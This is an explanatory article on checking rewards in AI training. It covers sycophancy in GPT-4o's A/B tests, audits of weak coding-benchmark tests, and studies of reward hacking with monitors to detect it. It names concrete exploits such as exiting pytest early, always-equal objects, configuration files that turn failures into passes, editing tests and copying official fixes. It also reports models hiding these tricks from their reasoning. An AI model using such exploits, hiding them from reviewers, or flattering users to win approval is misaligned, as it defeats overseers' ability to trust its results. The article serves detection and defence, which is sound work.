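A later measurement can still depend on the user's approval. One way to check is to imagine a user who fully believes a wrong answer. The television still lacks 8K resolution and the shop still charges the wrong total, so those facts can contradict the user's approval. But the same belief may well lead the user to click the thumbs-up button and come back the next day, so neither action is an independent check on the answer. The requirement is again conditional independence, which here means that among wrong outputs, a user's approval should not make a good recorded outcome more likely.

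| Later measurement | Effect of a wrong answer that the user believes | Independence from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Click or accepted suggestion | Counts as a success | None |
| Return to the product | Probably counts as a success | Little |
| Edit still in the code | Counts as a success until somebody finds the fault | Partial |
| Review by somebody unaware of the first verdict | Depends on whether the reviewer has better evidence | Partial |
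| Automatic record of what customers paid | Shows the wrong total | High, if the correct total comes from another source |

Return visits come later than clicks, but flattery can produce both. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, one version of GPT-4o won OpenAI's April 2025 A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned against that version. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success, but still counted daily, weekly or monthly returns as a sign of usefulness.

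People may return to a product because it helps them or because they have become attached to it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use correlated with worse outcomes for users, but people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Either way, heavy use is poor evidence of benefit. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, and some protested. Any measure based on retention would have counted those users as successes.

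The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that a tutor could even raise retention by teaching less in each session. It also notes that an A/B test provides just one bit of information per proposed update, because it only decides between two versions. A/B testing therefore puts far less pressure on a model than reinforcement learning does, though in April 2025 one such decision was enough to release a sycophantic model.

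Unsolicited reports can have the same weakness. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who described having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails sounded like praise, but the chatbot had been validating delusions, and the people it misled were poorly placed to report the harm.

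### Setting the waiting period and the sample

Liang and colleagues calculate how much a trainer can miss by judging too early. Suppose that the benefit to a user at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. At step t, the benefits of two policies can differ by at most γ^t (r_max − r_min). Adding up every step after step N gives the largest possible error in comparing them:

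γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If benefits lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total difference is at most 10. A judgment made at step 0 can then be off by up to 9, one made after ten steps by up to 3.1, and one made after fifty steps by up to 0.05.

The formula leaves out two problems with waiting longer for an outcome: more unrelated events can affect it, and the model keeps changing in the meantime. A ten-day wait would span 48 of Cursor's five-hour cycles, so the outcome would describe a model the company had replaced long before. Fast outcomes are therefore better suited to rewards, and slow ones to checking whether the fast ones can be trusted.

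A trainer can choose the waiting period based on how long past failures took to appear. If half of the patches that people eventually revert are reverted within three days, and half of the remainder in each further three days, a ten-day wait will catch about 90% of them. A 9% reversion rate after ten days then implies an eventual rate of about 10%. This estimate excludes faults that nobody would find without an audit. Every patch also needs the same waiting period, or the newest model can look best only because its failures have had less time to appear.

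The trainer should sample outputs at random when the model writes them, then try to learn what happened to each one. Suppose a trainer follows 400 outputs, learns the outcome of 300 and finds that 30 of those went badly. The failure rate among the known outcomes is 10%, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 7.5%, if all the missing cases went well, to 32.5%, if they all went badly. The trainer can narrow this range by tracing the missing cases, but not by collecting more reports from volunteers.

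*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Cursor's autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, but even that many records cannot show whether the accepted code works.

Randomly assigning users to model versions helps separate the models' effect on reversion rates from other causes. Changes of plan will lead people to discard good patches from both versions about equally often, so a difference in reversion rates larger than chance would produce suggests that the models caused it. The comparison does not show which individual patches were wrong. It also requires many patches. A trainer needs about 3,800 from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reversion rate from 10% to 12% at the 5% significance level. For a rarer failure that rises from 1% to 1.2%, the trainer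 needs about 43,000 from each.

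## Checking the tests that reward code

Before training starts, a trainer who rewards code for passing tests can look for errors in those tests by running the model's patch and a reference solution on the same input and comparing the results. A reference solution is a fix that people have good reason to think correct.

### What the standard check misses

Most training tasks for coding agents come from the history of open-source projects. A task consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request), the code at the time, the fix that the project's developers adopted (the reference), and the tests they wrote for it. Dataset builders usually confirm that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference.

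*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check tries the tests on only two programs. Tests can separate those two and still accept most of the wrong programs that a model might write. One task was to fix an image-inverting function that failed on black-and-white images. The only test that counted towards the reward called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward.

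Running more of a project's existing tests catches a few more faulty patches. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on patches from three coding tools, using only patches that had passed the benchmark. On average, 7.8% of them failed. But existing tests cover only what the developers thought to check, so an audit also needs new tests.

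### Looking for wrong patches that pass

Suppose the tests for the checkout patch try only one pair of discount codes. An audit then has five steps:

1. Ask a language model, the attacker, for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. One such patch might correct the total for the tested pair and no other.
2. Run the tests on each patch, since the attacker is often wrong about what will pass.
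3. Run each passing patch and the reference on new inputs, such as other pairs of codes, and compare the results. This is called differential testing. It is needed because a patch that passes may simply be correct.
4. For each wrong patch, write a test that should catch it.
5. Run the new test on the reference and on the wrong patch. Keep it only if the reference passes and the wrong patch fails.

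*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applied these steps to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the fix to avoid, and proposed up to three patches per task. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker, 25 of its 127 patches passed, covering 14 of the 49 tasks.

The third step compared the passing patches with the reference fix. On three of those 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were the reference fix or trivial rewordings of it. For the remaining patches, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which inputs the issue described. Rajan ran each script twice on the reference, to drop inputs whose results vary by chance, and once on each patch. On 11 tasks (22.4%), a passing patch behaved differently from the reference.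 The paper's first version, in June 2026, skipped this comparison and reported 28.6%.

Comparing passing patches with the reference fix matters even more when the attacker has not seen the reference. When Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker, had no excerpt of the reference to avoid, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it had the excerpt. When a fault is small, the shortest way to pass the tests may be to fix it. The model may also have memorised some of these fixes, which are public.

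| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the reference | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. In the middle row, each run found 28 or 29 vulnerable tasks, but the three runs together found 35. A rate like this depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The bottom row is closest to a model in training, which does not see the reference, though that model gets far more than three attempts at each task.

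These samples are small and come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and a difference from the reference is not always an error. A person read the patches that passed in the first audit and found clear cheating on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%).

Rajan also checked whether these weaknesses show up in public results. Sonnet 5.5 had exploited 28 tasks in its first run. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap arises because an attacker can exploit only tasks that it can pass, and tasks that one model can pass tend to be ones that others can pass too. After allowing for this and pooling the three runs, Rajan still found a modest effect (p = 0.014). A high pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a particular task has weak tests.

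When the output is data rather than a patch, an auditor can test a grader by damaging the right answer and checking whether it still passes. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, made 780 wrong versions by scaling values, adding noise or deleting entries, and ran the official graders on them. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. An AI agent had earlier spent up to an hour attacking each task. It finished on four of these five graders and fooled none of them. Damaging the right answer needs no attacker and leaves no dispute about whether the result is wrong.

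### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows what the tests would accept from a model trying to exploit them. Rajan also examined what tests had accepted from a model doing ordinary work. SWE-smith, a public dataset, includes 5,016 records of an AI agent fixing bugs, which its makers used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept a record only if the agent's patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Rajan compared 873 of these patches, each from a different task, with the reference.

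| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong fix, according to a reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewer was another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which read the issue, both patches and the results of running them. It judged 91 of the 169 differences harmless, because they involved things like ordering, formatting or random draws, and 18 unclear. By its judgment, only about one in nine of the patches that differed from the reference was a wrong fix. Some of the wrong fixes treated the tested input as a special case, and another left out security checks.

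A second reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not see the first set of verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and marked 32 others as wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled these cases. Claude models also wrote the inputs for the comparison, so the reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. The reviewers saw only differences that the scripts had found, so they could not add any the scripts had missed.

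Other training sets gave lower rates. Reviewers found wrong fixes in 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

### Repairs that need checking too

When an audit finds a wrong patch that passes the tests, a model can write a new test to catch it, but that test may also reject correct code. In Rajan's first repair experiment, 65 of 105 such tests (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. They contained ordinary mistakes, such as importing from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of the documented behavior. A trainer who added one of these tests to the reward would give zero to every correct fix.

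*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports the same problem in test suites that models wrote for short programming exercises. The suites rejected correct solutions at rates of 58% to 92%. Keeping only the suites that accepted a known correct solution cut the rate to 5% or less, but this kept only 20% to 39% of the suites by Qwen models and 7% to 10% of those by Llama models. The paper notes that a known correct solution is often unavailable outside benchmarks, where finding one may be the task itself.

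Rajan then asked an AI judge whether each new test would block the wrong patch it was meant to catch. The judge answered yes 92 times across four versions of the experiment. Running the tests could settle 61 of these answers, and 30 of the 61 were wrong.

| Result on the reference | Result on the wrong patch | Effect of adding the test | "Blocked" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Blocks the wrong patch | 31 |
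| Pass | Pass | Changes nothing | 16 |
| Fail | Either | Rejects a correct fix | 14 |

All 14 verdicts in the bottom row came from the version that did not first check the reference, where the judge was wrong on 14 of 19 decidable verdicts. Running the tests on the reference first removed that kind of error, but the judge was still wrong on 16 of the remaining 42. In the version without the check, the judge reported that 7 of the 8 vulnerable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A judge that only reads a test has to predict what the program will do, while running the program shows this in seconds.

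Running tests can also give misleading results if the surrounding scripts are faulty. Rajan found two faults in the audit's code, neither of which produced an error message. One script paired the new tests with the wrong patches. Another applied only the parts of a patch that fit and ran the tests anyway.

The method works much better when every repair is checked on both programs. Later audits found 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data, and for 290 of them the model wrote a test that the reference passed and the wrong fix failed. The execution checks on SWE-bench Verified cost less than $15 in model fees, so saving money is a poor reason to rely on a judge.

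Some evidence suggests that stronger tests improve training. Liu, Wang and colleagues strengthened thousands of loose test suites, then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the stronger ones. After 200 steps, the copy trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The other copy never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Yet by step 250, the copy trained with the stronger tests had solved fewer of its training tasks on all eight attempts (29.0%, compared with 40.9%), presumably because the original tests accepted some incorrect solutions from the other copy.

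Most comparisons in the paper rest on single training runs. The stronger tests only had to pass on the reference solution and fail on the old code, and the experimenters confirmed for just 20 tasks that the tests blocked a specific wrong patch. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points. The benefit of stronger tests probably depends on how easily the model can find the gaps in weaker ones.

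### Witness tests

Differential testing compares everything a program does, including details that nobody asked for. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, avoid some of this by giving the task's instructions and the reference different jobs. The instructions determine what to test, and the reference determines whether the expected result is right. They call a test a witness against a patch if it meets three conditions:

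- it checks something that the instructions require
- the reference passes it
- the patch fails it.

Let T be the set of behaviours that the official tests check, P the set that the instructions require, and G the set that the reference has. In a well-formed task,

T ⊆ P ⊆ G

A patch that passes the official tests is known to be right only within T. Any errors lie in the part of P outside T, so an auditor should look there. The part of G outside P contains choices that the reference's author was free to make differently, so testing for them would be unfair.

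TestJack uses an AI agent to list the requirements, note which ones the tests cover, inspect code in the patch that the tests never run, and write a test for each suspected fault. A second agent rejects tests that check for anything the instructions don't require. The instructions for one task required a music server to store the locations of album artwork in its database, which meant adding a column. The official test checked only that the server found the image files, so one model's patch passed without creating the column. TestJack's witness test set up a temporary database and checked for the column.

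Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 attempts by recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, and refuted 1,545 (34.4%).

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Success rate before and after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
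| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounts for four fifths of the refutations. The refutation rate on the other four benchmarks combined is about 19%. The correction can only lower success rates, because the audit did not check the 4,375 failed attempts for good patches.

A full audit of every attempt is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper variant on three of the benchmarks. It writes extra tests for each task from the instructions, then audits up to three randomly chosen attempts per task and runs any witness tests it finds on all the other attempts. This variant found 72.4% of the errors the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of the variant's refutations. Nobody reviews a shared test again for each new patch, so one questionable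 test can refute dozens of attempts.

Most of the variant's success came from looking at real attempts. The extra tests written from the instructions alone found 13.4% of the full audit's refutations. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which also strengthens tests before seeing any attempts, found 9.9%. A test suite that is hardened once and then used for thousands of training steps may therefore miss later mistakes that nobody anticipated.

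### Tests that reject correct code

A test suite can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the issue never specified. One suite imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name failed at once.
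- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra functionality. One issue described a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. If the other 362 tasks had no such flaws, that rate would be 16.4%.

In July, OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review classified 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, while a panel of engineers classified 34.1% as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The tasks counted as broken include those with overly strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, or tests that check too little. The engineers selected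 tests that check too little as the most common issue for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

An auditor can search for overly strict tests by writing correct patches and checking whether any fail. For each of 17,861 training tasks that had passed the standard check, Liu, Wang and colleagues had a model write plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the reference. A wrong patch earned the full reward in 30.0% of the tasks, and a correct one earned nothing in 17.6%. One of the correct patches that earned nothing added a missing option to a program's help message, as the issue had asked. It failed because the test required a function to return the message instead of printing it. The scores came from running the tests, but a model decided which patches were correct.

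In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rejecting correct answers did less damage than accepting wrong ones. With code, tests that reject correct solutions may also reward the wrong ability. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. In training, such a test would reward recall over a sound fix based on the issue alone.

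Tightening a loose suite can easily make it too strict. If a new test requires the reference solution's exact error message, the reference will pass and some wrong patches will fail, but so will correct patches that word the message differently. SWE-ABS therefore has a model look for tests that depend on such details and rewrite them. Running each new test on a second correct solution would check for this more directly.

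### Why the rates differ so much

The audits have produced rates from below 1% to nearly 60%, but they did not measure the same thing.

| Audit | What it examined | What counted as wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, stronger attacker | 49 tasks | Any patch that passes and differs from the reference | 57.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | 2,848 passing attempts on DeepSWE | Failing a witness test | 43.5% |
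| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 17,861 training tasks | A passing patch that a model judges wrong | 30.0% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Passing patches from three tools | Any difference from the reference | 29.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified | Failing a witness test | 7.6% |
| Rajan, SWE-smith | 873 rewarded patches | A difference on a described case that a model judges wrong | 6.9% |
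| Rajan, DeepSWE | 1,344 passing patches | A difference on a stated requirement that three model verdicts call wrong | 0.9% |

The rates differ partly because they count different things. A task counts as vulnerable if any one of several attacks succeeds, whereas a rewarded patch is a single attempt by a model that was usually trying to solve the problem. The rate among ordinary attempts indicates how common accepted errors are at the start of training. Training makes successful exploits more common, so the attack rate indicates how much those errors could increase.

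The task set also matters. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small fixes and has undergone human review. DeepSWE's tasks are larger pieces of new work with many requirements, any of which the tests may miss. Its makers wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks, but it still had one of the highest rates in the TestJack audit.

Rajan audited passing patches on DeepSWE, as did Yao and colleagues, but their error rates differ by a factor of almost fifty, probably mainly because they defined an error differently. In Rajan's audit, 542 of 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, close to TestJack's 43.5%. Two model reviewers both called 47 of these wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of the 47 (0.9% of all the patches), judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided, so Rajan treats 0.9% as a lower bound.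 The comparison is rough because the two audits also used different versions of the benchmark and different attempts. Unless people read a sample of the disputed patches, there is no good way to tell which figure is more accurate.

### When the reference is the problem

The serious objection to all these audits is that a reference solution is just one programmer's answer, with its own quirks. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 patches that differed from the reference and judged 22 certainly wrong (28.6%) and 4 correct (5.2%). They could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%), even though they had the issue, the code and the failing tests.

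The instructions do not always specify the correct behavior either. One DeepSWE task asked for a flag showing whether a text window was following its newest line, but did not say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling was off. The reference solution set it to false. All 30 attempts that TestJack examined set it to true, which is an equally sensible reading. The cheaper variant found such gaps in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

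Yao and colleagues excuse a failure if the instructions never state the requirement and more than half of the models miss it, so that models are not penalized for a vague request. This rule relies on agreement between models, which often make the same mistakes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it may excuse failures to meet requirements that were clear but that most models neglected.

The reference is sometimes wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues rejected 5.2% of the tasks they audited because the reference did not fully fix the issue. Rajan found 15 patches in SWE-smith's data that followed the issue more closely than the reference did. When the reference is wrong, discarding new tests that it fails throws out correct ones. If a model's patch has the same fault as the reference, comparing their outputs won't reveal it. The existing tests are unlikely to catch the fault either, because the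 same developers often wrote them with the reference in mind.

Comparing behaviour also cannot catch a model that copies the official fix. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the environments for many tasks contained the project's later history, including that fix. In one training run, the share of attempts that looked at this history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. A copied fix passes every test, old or new, so the researchers removed the later history and blocked network access.

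## Comparing the reward with held-out tests and AI reviewers during code training

An audit before training will miss some exploits, so a trainer also needs a check that runs throughout training without affecting the reward. For code, this check usually combines held-out tests, which the model never sees, with an AI reviewer that reads a sample of the patches.

### The gap to watch

Suppose every attempt goes through both sets of tests. Let R be the share of attempts that pass the rewarded tests and H the share that pass the held-out ones. Attempts that pass both cancel out, so

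R − H = (share that pass only the rewarded tests) − (share that pass only the held-out tests)

When a model is getting better at programming, R and H rise together. When it is learning to exploit the rewarded tests, R keeps rising while H levels off or falls. These invented counts per 1,000 attempts show why the gap alone can still mislead:

| Step | Pass rewarded tests | Pass both | Pass only held-out tests | Gap | Rewarded attempts that fail held-out tests |
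|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 0 points | 10% |
| 100 | 600 | 540 | 10 | 5 points | 10% |
| 200 | 700 | 490 | 10 | 20 points | 30% |

At step 0, the gap is zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out. By step 100 the gap has opened, but only because the model passes more often and the rewarded tests reject less good code. The real change comes between steps 100 and 200, when the last column triples and H falls from 55% to 50%. A trainer should therefore record both verdicts for each attempt, not just the two averages, and plot the last column as well as the gap. That column is a rough estimate of the hacked share, since it includes some honest mistakes and leaves out any error that both sets of tests accept.

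The log should also record the task, the training step, the reason for each failure and every file the model wrote. A timeout on a held-out test is much less suspicious than a wrong answer, and an edited test file may be the only trace of an exploit. If the code is saved, a trainer who discovers a new exploit at step 400 can search for it in the attempts from step 50.

Held-out tests usually take little enough compute to run on every attempt. If they take too much, testing a sample about every ten steps is a reasonable compromise, since a model can learn an exploit in fewer than 100 steps. If 10% of 500 rewarded attempts fail the held-out tests, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a rise to 15% would be noticeable. The standard error is somewhat larger if many of the attempts are at the same task.

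### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, ran this comparison on four open models: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model trained for 500 steps of GRPO on hard programming-contest problems. The reward came from pytest, a standard tool for running Python tests, plus a small reward for formatting. Pytest runs the model's code and loads files that the model supplies, which leaves at least three ways to pass without solving the problem:

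- end the program with a success code before pytest records the failure
- return an object that Python treats as equal to anything
- add a configuration file that changes failures to passes in pytest's report.

The experimenters also wrote a strict evaluator and used it only for auditing. It called the model's function on the same test inputs in an isolated process and compared the results as text. None of the three tricks works against it.

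In one set of runs, the prompt described the tricks. The pass rate on the leaky evaluator rose for all four models, while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks in the prompt delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. In the other set, the prompt mentioned no tricks, but the models had earlier trained on synthetic documents about how the testing environment works. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict one for every model, and the three tricks accounted for most of the gap. Gemma and Llama mainly ended the program early, the larger Qwen model mainly used the configuration file, and the smaller Qwen model started hacking later and hacked less.

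The gap between the leaky and strict evaluators understated the problem for the Qwen models. They passed the strict evaluator on some tasks, but mostly by hard-coding the test cases. The strict evaluator could not catch this because it used the same inputs as the leaky one. A good held-out check needs isolation to protect against tampering and new inputs to protect against memorised answers.

Hu and colleagues counted an attempt as a hack only if it passed the leaky evaluator, failed the strict one, and contained one of the three tricks in its code. They checked both the code and the evaluators' results because an attempt can fail the strict evaluator for unrelated reasons, and a program that contains a trick might never reach it or might be correct without it.

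A reviewer who read only the models' reasoning would have missed much of the hacking. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the reasoning with the code in the confirmed hacks from the runs without hints. The reasoning left out the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the Qwen models and nearly all cases for Gemma and Llama, although nobody had trained the models to conceal anything. An AI reviewer therefore needs to see the code and the other files as well as the reasoning.

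### How a few bad examples spread

A small share of hacked solutions early in training can be a poor guide to how much hacking occurs later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which both the reward and the true score can be computed exactly. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It works in two files, one with the problem and one with the test. It can write a correct expression, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The reward depends on the test file as the model leaves it. The true score, which the model never receives, measures whether the expression solves the original problem.

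The experiment followed a common training sequence. OpenAI's o4-mini first produced about 16,000 worked examples, and the experimenters kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Smaller models learned to imitate these examples, then went through reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples that passed the test | 1.2% |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Near 0% |
| Peak during reinforcement learning (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B) | 80–90% |
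| Final evaluation (Qwen2.5-7B) | 96.3% |

The 1.2% is fewer than 200 examples. The filter could not remove them because it relied on the same test that they had passed through cheating. A trainer who measured hacking just before reinforcement learning would have found almost none, but the affected models were exploiting the test within 100 steps. In some models the true score fell as the hacking spread, so the exploit replaced correct solutions as well as failed ones. The final figure is for a model that always chooses its most likely next word, and with ordinary random sampling it was 85.0%.

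Without the worked examples, only two of eight models learned to hack. Even after training on them, Llama-3.1-8B kept a hacking rate near zero. In another experiment with 2,000 examples, the experimenters varied the hacked portion from 5% to 20%. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time in every case, but reached that rate sooner when more of the examples were hacked. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest portion and at roughly half with the larger ones.

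How each model learned to hack also affected how it hacked. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, left the test intact and changed the target to a number it could reach. A monitor that checked only for edits to the test file would have caught every hack by the 7B model and none by the 3B model.

In this game, a wrong expression that passes must be a hack, because the original test is exact. But with ordinary programming tests, a program written in good faith can pass three simple tests and fail a fourth that includes an empty list. When Khalifa and colleagues moved to two standard coding benchmarks, with up to three visible tests per problem and the rest hidden, they did not treat failing a hidden test as proof of cheating. They gave a language model, GPT-5-nano, the solution and both sets of tests,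 and it flagged hacking only if the code copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could not work in general.

### Held-out tests, AI judges and file checks

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three detectors with human review: held-out tests, AI judges, and a simple program that recorded any change to the test files. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, along with the visible tests and the script that ran them, all of which the agents could edit. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The AI judges read the problem and the final solution. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

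The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the published percentages correspond to these counts for the three agents together:

| Type of attempt | Failed visible tests | Passed visible, failed held-out | Passed all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 132 | 4 | 258 |
| Heuristic solution | 25 | 3 | 3 |
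| Reward hack | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct solution, test file deleted | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A heuristic solution handles many inputs without solving the problem, for instance by computing the answer for small cases and returning 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify such solutions as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking.

The held-out tests flagged nine attempts (middle column). Four of these were honest and had failed only one held-out test each. The held-out tests caught two of the five reward hacks. Two of the other three were clumsy attempts at hard-coding that failed even the visible tests, and in the fifth, Gemini had edited the test script although its solution was correct. Three heuristic solutions passed every test in both sets. The held-out tests were a random sample of the same collection as the visible ones, and that collection covered some problems so poorly that a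 shortcut could pass both sets.

The AI judges did better. On the 290 attempts by Codex and Claude at sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors that the reviewers could identify, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed four cases. The judges read only the solution, so the file check was better suited to finding changes to the tests. It caught Gemini's edit and also flagged the deletions, which look like routine cleanup.

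These results explain why Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little. They were looking for bad behaviour, including failed attempts at it, whereas a trainer cares most about code that earns a reward without working. All nine attempts in the middle column did this, whether or not the agent meant to cheat, and so did the three heuristic solutions that passed everything. The held-out tests found nine of these twelve known errors.

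There may have been other exploits, because people reviewed only the attempts that a detector had flagged and some heuristic solutions, and spot-checked the rest. An exploit that the judges and the tests all missed would count as an honest success. The judges' near-perfect record therefore shows only that they rarely missed what another detector found. The Codex and Claude attempts also included only 12 positive cases, too few to distinguish the better judges from one another.

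Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *HACKTRACE* how much a narrow review can miss. They collected 173,561 coding sessions from Qwen3-8B, mostly with prompts that encouraged shortcuts, and at first asked an AI judge to label only the sessions that passed the visible tests or changed those tests. An audit of the remainder found failed shortcuts, such as hard-coded answers that were wrong. Judging the remainder in full added 8,413 positive cases. Failed shortcuts earn no reward, so training does not directly reinforce them, but they can show early on what the model is trying.

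### Do detectors transfer?

A judge that works on short contest solutions may not work on a long session in which an agent edits files and runs commands. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) put eleven public datasets into a common format and tested six inexpensive language models on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. The transcripts included padded answers, hard-coded solutions, altered graders and deception. Each model estimated the probability that a transcript contained reward hacking. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen transcript with reward hacking gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

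| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | Clean transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 91.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

Grok's score is not quite comparable with the others, because the model became unavailable before the experimenters could test it on MALT, one of the two datasets of long sessions with tools. Those two datasets were the hardest. The four best detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on them than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Session length may not be the only cause, since the two datasets also contain different tasks and kinds of hack. But they are the most similar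 to what a coding agent produces in training, so the pooled scores overstate how well the detectors would work there.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of hack. The four best detectors were at least 98% accurate when the model had rewritten its own grader, but only 54% to 72% accurate when it had tampered with the surrounding environment, such as by changing a timeout. The environment figures come from only 43 examples. GPT-5 Nano was unusual in that it was only 58% accurate on altered graders but 86% accurate on hard-coding and similar tricks, which were what it had to recognise as the monitor in the Countdown-Code experiments.

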